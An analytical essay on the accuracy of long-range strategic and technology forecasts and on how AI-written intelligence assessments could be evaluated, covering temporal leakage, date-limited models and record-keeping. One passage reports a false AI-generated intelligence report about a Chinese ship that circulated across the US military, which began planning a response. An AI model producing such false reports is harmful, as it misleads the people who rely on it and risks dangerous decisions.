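The nuclear result depends on very few events. India and Pakistan tested weapons within weeks of each other in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. No other country on the lists became a declared nuclear power. Tetlock asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both forecast years, so three countries account for all five positive answers at 25 years. The specialists deserve credit for picking them out of a list that included Iran, Iraq, Libya and Taiwan, but they had to be right about only two episodes, one of which involved neighbours who were watching each other.

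Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. The forecasters had about a minute per country. Their scale moved in steps of 10 percent, so they had to round a 3 percent risk down to zero, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

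The forecasts also show how much the ranking depends on what happened to occur. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 percent, and the generalists put it at 18 percent. There was no such attack, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better).

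### Technology, 20 to 30 years ahead

The most favourable long-range result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The five sources ranged from a think-tank report to a novel, Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020*. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements they felt competent to judge, from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average was 0.76.

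The test was fairly lenient. A technology counted as available if any country had built and successfully tested a complete system, put one on sale or tried one in the field. For example, three of the authors expected swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets, and that forecast could count as correct even if no army had bought such a swarm. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often delay buying a new weapon until they need it. They were strict, however, in treating hedged statements ("it is possible, if sufficient progress is made") as flat predictions.

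Nearly all the statements predict that something will exist, so the 0.76 mostly measures how often the ideas that military writers took seriously in the 1990s worked out. Testing whether the writers could tell good ideas from bad ones would require a list of the ideas they rejected. In one of the few negative forecasts, an author expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others expected an airborne laser that could destroy enemy aircraft. The average score across all the forecasts is respectable, but a planner in 2000 would have had to choose between these conflicting ones.

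The score also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted, an omission Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation. Such misses are common in civilian technology. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" chosen by MIT's *Technology Review*. Only four had reached annual sales above $10 billion, and the magazine had missed eight other technologies that became large businesses.

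Kott and Perconti compare their result with a few earlier ones. In 1981 a group of forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72 percent. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were less successful with their 1967 list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel assembled for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) rated fewer than half as good and timely, which is serious overconfidence for forecasts described as "very likely". But the forecasts about computers and communications were about 80 percent correct. Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with an average of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process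 or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

The lowest success rate comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which checked whether each event happened close to the predicted year. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those for 11 years or more did. Quantitative methods were better than experts at predicting when something would happen, though experts were better at judging whether it would happen at all.

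Mullins, a member of that team, later repeated the exercise for long-range forecasts only, in a study commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins checked 435 forecasts from well-known reports, such as *The Limits to Growth*, and found that about 35 percent had succeeded. Population forecasts succeeded most often, at 41 percent, and economic forecasts least often, at 18 percent.

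### Why the headline figures cannot be ranked

Side by side, the results look contradictory:

| Study | Horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues, nuclear specialists | 5 to 25 years | Right side of 50% | 96% |
| Tetlock and colleagues, nuclear generalists | 5 to 25 years | Right side of 50% | 94% |
| Mandel and Barnes | Up to about 1 year | Right side of 50% | 94% |
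| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | Technology exists, with partial credit | 76% |
| Albright | Up to 33 years | Panel's opinion | Under 50% |
| Mullins | 10 years or more | Close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Close to the predicted date | 14% |

The generalists were right in 94 percent of the nuclear cases, only slightly better than the 92 percent or so they would have scored by always predicting "no change", because most countries on Tetlock's list never came near to testing a weapon. The similar scores in the table are therefore weak evidence that generalists forecasting nuclear proliferation over as much as 25 years were as good as professional analysts forecasting the Middle East over six months.

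Accuracy scores depend just as much on how the forecasts are graded. Kott and Perconti's 81 statements score 76 percent on average. The score is 81 percent if every statement that was at least half true counts as a success, 73 percent if only those more than half true count, and 89 percent if a forecast only needs to have pointed to a promising line of research.

Fye and Mullins counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. A technology that arrives much too early fails under this rule, whereas Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks. The rule also allows for events that come somewhat late. The forecast of oil demand in *Global Trends 2015* was wrong for 2015, but it would probably have passed because demand reached the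 predicted 100 million barrels a day around 2019.

The two studies that used the same rule also disagree. Mullins found that 37 percent of long-range technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 14 percent in the earlier work. Mullins used different documents, and that alone may explain the difference.

All these researchers also had to select forecasts they could grade. Mullins began with 761 that looked specific enough and could verify only 435. *Global Trends 2015*, the one intelligence report in the collection, supplied a single verified forecast, which was wrong, so the results are almost no evidence of how accurate such reports are. The selection probably favours subjects with good official statistics, such as population, but nobody knows whether the forecasts left out were more or less accurate than those graded.

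Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explained why Open Philanthropy had learned so little from the study it paid for. Old forecasts were often vague and rarely included probabilities. Mullins had compared the success rates with those of an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser did not find that benchmark convincing. He would have preferred a poll of educated people from the time of the forecast, or a simple extension of the existing trend. This criticism is fair, because whether a 35 percent success rate is good depends on how well extending the trend would have done.

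### Whether short-range skill carries over

It is rarely practical to wait 25 years to find out whether a forecaster is accurate. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists in that field what to study, and their top priorities included ways of validating forecasts that had only partly come due. The simplest way would be to score forecasters over a year or two and rely on the best of them for longer-range questions.

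Forecasting skill persists over short periods. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years, and those who did well early tended to keep doing well. Accuracy also fell slowly as forecasts looked further ahead. An online discussion of Muehlhauser's article, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a finding that the tournament's best forecasters, or superforecasters, were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were at 125 days. Mandel and Barnes likewise found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for less than six months and those for up to a year.

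In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) examined 743 scored predictions by Open Philanthropy staff about the results of grants and found no clear link between how far ahead they looked and how accurate they were. But only 13 percent of the staff's predictions looked four years or more ahead, and staff usually graded their own. Prieto suspects that they made long-range predictions only when the question seemed manageable. If so, accuracy did not clearly decline with range because the long-range questions were easier.

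There is much less evidence on forecasts beyond ten years. In Tetlock's data, the nuclear specialists were ahead of the generalists at 5 years and still ahead at 25, while the border specialists never led. Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasters with an early advantage lose accuracy more slowly. They extend the accuracy curves to suggest that the nuclear specialists would still do better than chance at 100 years.

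The data are too weak to support that extrapolation, because the horizons overlap. Anyone who said in 1997 that Pakistan would probably test a weapon within 5 years also had to say so for 10 and 25 years. Pakistan tested in 1998, so a correct forecast about the following year earned credit at all three horizons. The only nuclear test that came well over ten years after a forecast was North Korea's, which followed the 1988 forecasts, and only four specialists and nine generalists made those. The forecasters also deserve some credit for the many countries that did not test in all that time, but a forecast of "no change" would have earned that credit too.

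Four of the nine border changes happened more than ten years after the forecasts. The chance of a border change cannot fall as the forecast period gets longer, so the published averages imply that the generalists gave those four an average chance of at most about 35 percent.

Fye's results suggest that accuracy falls steeply after ten years. Mullins found no further fall after that, with success rates of 34 percent at 10 years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 and 36 percent beyond 20. But the allowed error grew with the horizon, so longer-range forecasts could have missed by more years without lowering the success rate. A proper test would follow the same people from short-range questions to long-range ones, which neither study did.

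The Soviet estimates suggest that a short record will mislead when a forecast's later years depend on an assumption that its early years did not test. The October 1963 forecast of Soviet ICBMs was accurate for two years, while it rested on satellite photographs, but failed once it depended on a belief about how many missiles Moscow wanted. A demographer's early accuracy is more likely to continue, because the births and deaths that determine next year's population also shape the population in 15 years.

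Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought superforecasters and subject specialists together for four months to discuss threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from artificial intelligence. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. The superforecasters had the better-documented record on short-range questions and the specialists knew more about the subject, but existing studies do not show which should count for more in forecasts several decades ahead.

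## What a long record can show about strategic assessments written by AI

An AI strategic assessment is a judgment, written wholly or mainly by an AI system, about the long-run course of states, technologies or conflicts. Governments have begun to use AI in intelligence work, but almost all the documented uses are short-range or leave the judgment to people. Hardly any AI strategic assessments exist yet that a reviewer could check after five or ten years. Anyone predicting how accurate such assessments will be has to rely on experiments with other kinds of forecasts or on analogy with human estimates.

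### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The CIA first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed this in April 2026, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in the writing. Neither article gives the report's subject, so it may not have addressed long-range questions.

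Ellis also expects AI "coworkers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help them draft key judgments. Drafting will be hard to separate from thinking, because the key judgments contain an estimate's main conclusions, which reviewers usually score. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" among the agencies' tools.

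The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images, labels its AI products "machine-generated GEOINT". Its director said in June 2025 that no humans took part in sending them out, Breaking Defense reported. Such products describe the present, and mistakes in them can matter within hours. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, and the military began planning a response.

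So far, AI mostly assists people with long-range work. In the OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, a November 2025 survey of 167 practitioners, most said they used AI to scan for signs of change, analyse data or support scenario writing. A smaller group used it as an analytical partner. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, describes an Australian state government that tried using language models to generate scenarios. Scenarios without stated probabilities are as hard to score when a model writes them as they were in *Global Trends*.

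*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that its research system got 73 percent of yes-or-no predictions right at 12 months, 67 percent at 24 months and 59 percent at 60 months. The system's Brier score was 0.18. The paper mistakenly treats any score below 0.25, the result of always answering 50 percent, as a sign of good calibration. Five-year predictions scored by January 2026 must also have used questions from January 2021 or earlier. Unless the system was already running then, its training text may have described the events it was predicting.

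### Asking a model for the Soviet force of 1985

The same problem affects any attempt to re-run an old estimate. A tester could give a model the evidence the agencies had in 1975, tell it to ignore everything later, and ask what share of its long-range missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would replace by 1985. The agencies said over 90 percent, and the actual figure was 56 percent. A model that answered 60 percent would seem much more accurate than the agencies.

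But a current model's training data probably includes accounts of the Soviet forces of 1985. It may also include the CIA's 1989 explanation of why the earlier forecasts were too high, in which case the model could give the right reasons along with the right number. This is leakage, which occurs when a model has information about the outcome that the tester assumes it lacks. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures leakage as the average amount by which a test on past events understates the error the model would have without that information. If a model's error would be 0.24 without the information but is 0.14 with it, the leakage is 0.10.

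Telling a language model to forget later events does not solve the problem, because the instruction doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training that store what it has learned. The model may stop mentioning a later event, but that event can still influence which evidence it treats as important and which outcome it treats as natural.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. 201 of the questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and 276 resolved after every model's training data had ended. The models did far better on the first group. Li and colleagues then told them to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023. This instruction removed 48 percent of the advantage, when it should have removed all of it.

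The older questions might simply have been easier, but human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. A comparison between two of the models is more convincing still. Both answered the same questions about late 2024, under the same instruction:

| Brier scores | Training data ends | Questions about late 2024 | Questions neither model had seen resolved |
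|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | About the end of 2024 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek was slightly worse where neither model could know the answer and much better where only DeepSeek could.

Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 percent and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which voted that March. But in more than 98 percent of the explanations that Li and colleagues audited under the instruction, the models referred to nothing after the cutoff, and their advantage persisted. Models trained to reason at length wrote slightly cleaner explanations but had a larger unexplained advantage, 0.097 against 0.067. A reviewer who found no anachronism in a model's argument about Soviet factories would therefore learn little about whether the model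 knew the answer.

The instruction's effect also varied by subject, closing 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder for models to suppress. If they are right, the Soviet missile force would be one of the worst subjects for a re-run, though nobody has tested this.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, developed a direct test for leakage, in which the tester asks about things that nobody could have predicted from the permitted evidence. For example, a tester could ask a model playing an analyst in 1975 who would lead the Soviet Union in 1985. If the model names Mikhail Gorbachev, who was a little-known regional party chief in 1975, the re-run is worthless. A model that passes might still be using other knowledge of later events.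 *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of economic forecasts, points out that such a question shows only that a model *could* use knowledge of the future. To show that it does, a tester has to compare forecasts, and the comparison has little statistical power when there are few outcomes.

Documents can also leak later information. Forecasting systems often search the web, and a page with an old date may contain later additions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses four defences: a date filter on the search engine, a second model that looks for later information in the results, date limits on data tools, and a block on the sites used to settle the questions. A file of evidence from 1975 would need similar care, because whoever assembled it now would know which reports turned out to matter.

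### Models that stop at a date

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before the date in question. Several groups have done this. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describe most of the existing families, and *DatedGPT* (2026) and *NoLBERT* (2025) present two others:

| Models | Training text ends | Can it write an assessment? |
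|---|---|---|
| StoriesLM | Various years from 1900 to 1963 | No, it only analyses text |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | Yes, in principle |
| Ranke-4B | Various years from 1913 to 1946 | Yes, in principle |
| Talkie | 1930 | Yes, in principle |
| NoLBERT | 1995 (and begins in 1976) | No, it only analyses text |
| ChronoGPT | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | Yes, in principle |
| DatedGPT | Every year from 2013 to 2024 | Yes, in principle |

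None of them stops in 1975, and copyright is one likely reason. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) chose to stop at the end of 1930 because American works up to then had entered the public domain.

The existing date-limited models do poorly on factual questions. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about famous events from before their cutoffs. Talkie, the best, gave a correct account with the right year for 34.5 percent of the events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 percent. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the chat version of Talkie scored 23 on knowledge questions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model, scored 98. A tester therefore currently has to choose between a model trained on text that reveals the outcome and one with too little knowledge to be a fair stand-in for a 1975 analyst. For this reason,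 He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, treat the accuracy of their date-limited models as a lower bound.

Some information about later events has leaked even into these models. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running series that a library catalogue had dated by its first volume. Leaks were rare, at under 1 percent of later events for every model, but a model that can recall only 6 percent of what it should have learned would also fail to recall most of what had leaked.

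Levine and colleagues made a first attempt to study foresight by measuring how surprising descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to Talkie. The level of surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the world became less familiar to the model for about thirty years, but it doesn't show how well Talkie could forecast. A sentence can be surprising because it contains a new word such as "transistor", and the study didn't have the model choose between events that happened and events that did not.

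Financial researchers have used date-limited models for real forecasts, with mixed results. In *DatedGPT*, models that had read text from the outcome period had a clear advantage in predicting stock returns. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only a modest advantage. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) tested numerical forecasting models, and versions trained on later data did worse than the version whose data stopped at the forecast date in at least 17 of 20 comparisons. Leakage of later data therefore does not always raise a score. But thousands of small daily price movements are much harder to memorize than the size of the Soviet missile force, so these results are weak evidence that leakage would be harmless in a re-run of the 1975 estimate.

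### Grading 25,000 old judgments

Models might be more useful for clerical work. A model could extract the 25,000 or more judgments that Abbot Smith thought too many to score, record each one's deadline and wording of likelihood, and propose a verdict on its accuracy.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well models do this. The nearest measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who had GPT-4o check explanations for faulty logic and for references to later events, and then compared a sample of 36 with human verdicts. Model and humans agreed on 94 percent of the sample in both tasks. The usual statistic, kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

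kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.86 for later references and 0.64 for logic. The logic figure is lower because nearly all the explanations were logically sound, so two graders who approved almost everything would have agreed about 85 percent of the time without reading carefully. Old estimates could raise the same problem, since Smith thought most of their judgments were easy and correct.

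A sample of 36 also leaves a wide margin of error. With two disagreements, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 99 percent. Across 25,000 judgments, a human would then dispute between about 200 and 4,700 verdicts. If agreement is about 94 percent, humans could measure it to within 3 percentage points by grading only about 240 randomly chosen judgments. They would need separate samples for missiles, economics and politics, because a grader that is reliable on launcher counts may be poor at deciding whether a regime faced "serious difficulties".

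The grading rule could affect the score more than the choice of grader does. Luo and colleagues used a model to grade TypewriterLM's answers, which scored 6.2 percent when they had to include the right year and 20.3 percent when they did not. A project on the old estimates would have to set its grading rules before the model started and publish the results under more than one.

Hindsight is harder to remove. Human reviewers can separate coding the claims from checking the outcomes, but a current model already knows many of the outcomes, and judging by Li and colleagues' results, telling it to ignore them would work least well on politics. It was also trained on the disputes over the record, and may have learned Senator Moynihan's charges more thoroughly than the reports that contradict them. No experiment has tested this for intelligence estimates, but a sensible precaution would be to make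 the model quote the passage it is grading and cite a dated source for every verdict, so that a person can check both.

The model also needs the option of giving no verdict. Mullins found that many old forecasts cannot be verified, and some of the true figures may not exist. A model that returned 25,000 confident verdicts would have made some of them up. Even 25,000 sound verdicts would amount to far fewer independent tests, because so many of the estimates shared the same assumptions.

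### Filing assessments now

Leakage disappears if a model makes its forecast before the event. Researchers already test models on events after their training data ends, though mostly over months. For horizons of five or ten years, someone has to file assessments now and wait. The Cold War reviewers repeatedly lacked information that would have been easy to save at the time, and AI systems add some items of their own:

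| What to record | Why a later reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, release date, settings and number of runs | The same question can get different answers from different versions or runs |
| All instructions, including the developer's hidden ones | They can contain recent facts or steer the answer |
| Copies of every source, with the date it became public | Web pages change and disappear |
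| Each judgment in full, with a probability and a deadline | "Likely" and "soon" cannot be scored reliably |
| The rule for settling each judgment, and who applies it | People who know the outcome will argue about the wording |
| The text before and after human editing | Otherwise nobody can tell whose judgment it was |
| Same-day forecasts from analysts and from "no change" | A score means little without a comparison |

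A model's release date is more useful than the developer's stated training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past that cutoff, but its weights can't contain anything from after its release. The row on editing matters because the CIA plans to use AI coworkers. The agency's analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI work, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*.

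This invented entry shows how much detail a rule for settling a forecast needs. "There is a 55 percent chance that China will have more than 1,500 nuclear warheads, including those in storage, on 1 January 2036. Settle by that year's Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook. If it gives a range, use the midpoint. If the yearbook no longer exists, a panel named in advance will choose another public count." Specifying that stored warheads count avoids the confusion between missiles and launchers that complicates the old forecasts. The yearbook figure would be an outside estimate, so the entry should allow for a second verdict if Chinese records ever become available.

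Everything a system produces for the file has to stay in it. If an agency ran a model twenty times and kept only the version it liked best, the score would partly measure how well the agency chose. An outside archive should hold the file, since ODNI closed the office that wrote *Global Trends* before three editions had reached their target years. Deadlines at one, three and five years would give earlier results, though early accuracy may not last.

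### When the model has gone

A ten-year review of an assessment written in 2026 will take place in 2036, when nobody will be using the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 in a January 2026 paper, and by September *Chronologic* was testing Gemini 3.7. Agencies can also stop using a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Defense One reported that in early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after the company declined to lift limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A ten-year record of distant predecessors is therefore nearly useless for deciding whether to trust the current model.

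Reviewers of AI assessments can judge something that lasts longer than the model, such as the method it used. The people who wrote the Soviet estimates changed between 1974 and 1986, but the overestimates of modernization continued, so the 1989 reviewers could criticize the method without considering who had applied it. But each team of analysts had started from the previous team's forecast. A new AI model may not inherit its predecessor's mistakes in that way, or it may inherit them by another route. Levine and colleagues note that modern models are closely related because their developers train them all, directly or indirectly, on the web.

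For methods, there is some direct evidence about AI. Telling a model to ignore what it knows failed with all nine models that Li and colleagues tried, from several companies, so that verdict already applies to more than one system. The training data of all nine ended within about nine months of one another, however, which says little about models ten years apart. To find out whether a method's advantage lasts, an institution would have to apply the same methods to each new model. In this invented example, each column covers a fresh set of questions:

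| Brier score | Model of 2026 | Model of 2028 | Model of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the file and gives odds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| It first works out how often such events happen | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The second method leads by 0.03 every time, so it would be reasonable to keep it for the model of 2032. If the lead had vanished by 2030, the method would only have been making up for a weakness of the earlier models. An 80 percent chance of detecting an average lead of 0.03 requires about (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 350 independent questions, assuming the difference between the two methods on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. Few strategic subjects provide that many in a decade.

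Findings about which types of question are hard to forecast should hold up better. The agencies' 1963 forecast of Soviet launchers failed in its later years because Moscow had not yet decided what to build. Even a better model could not detect a decision that nobody had made, but it might estimate more accurately what a government is likely to decide. The failure therefore shows that such questions are hard without setting a fixed limit on accuracy. This is an inference from human estimates, since no AI forecasts that look this far ahead have come due.

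A long record is most useful for judging the institution that checks the assessments. If a false report about a Chinese ship can reach the whole US military, replacing the model that helped write it does not repair the checks that failed to stop it. A ten-year record would show whether an agency had recorded its forecasts honestly, noticed when they went wrong and changed its methods, and those habits can outlast many models. But institutions also change, and some review their own work. Ellis, who announced the CIA's plans for AI coworkers, also led the internal review that endorsed the February 2026 retractions, according to the CIA. If officials who promote a system also decide which of its assessments count as failures, the record will need a reviewer from outside the agency.
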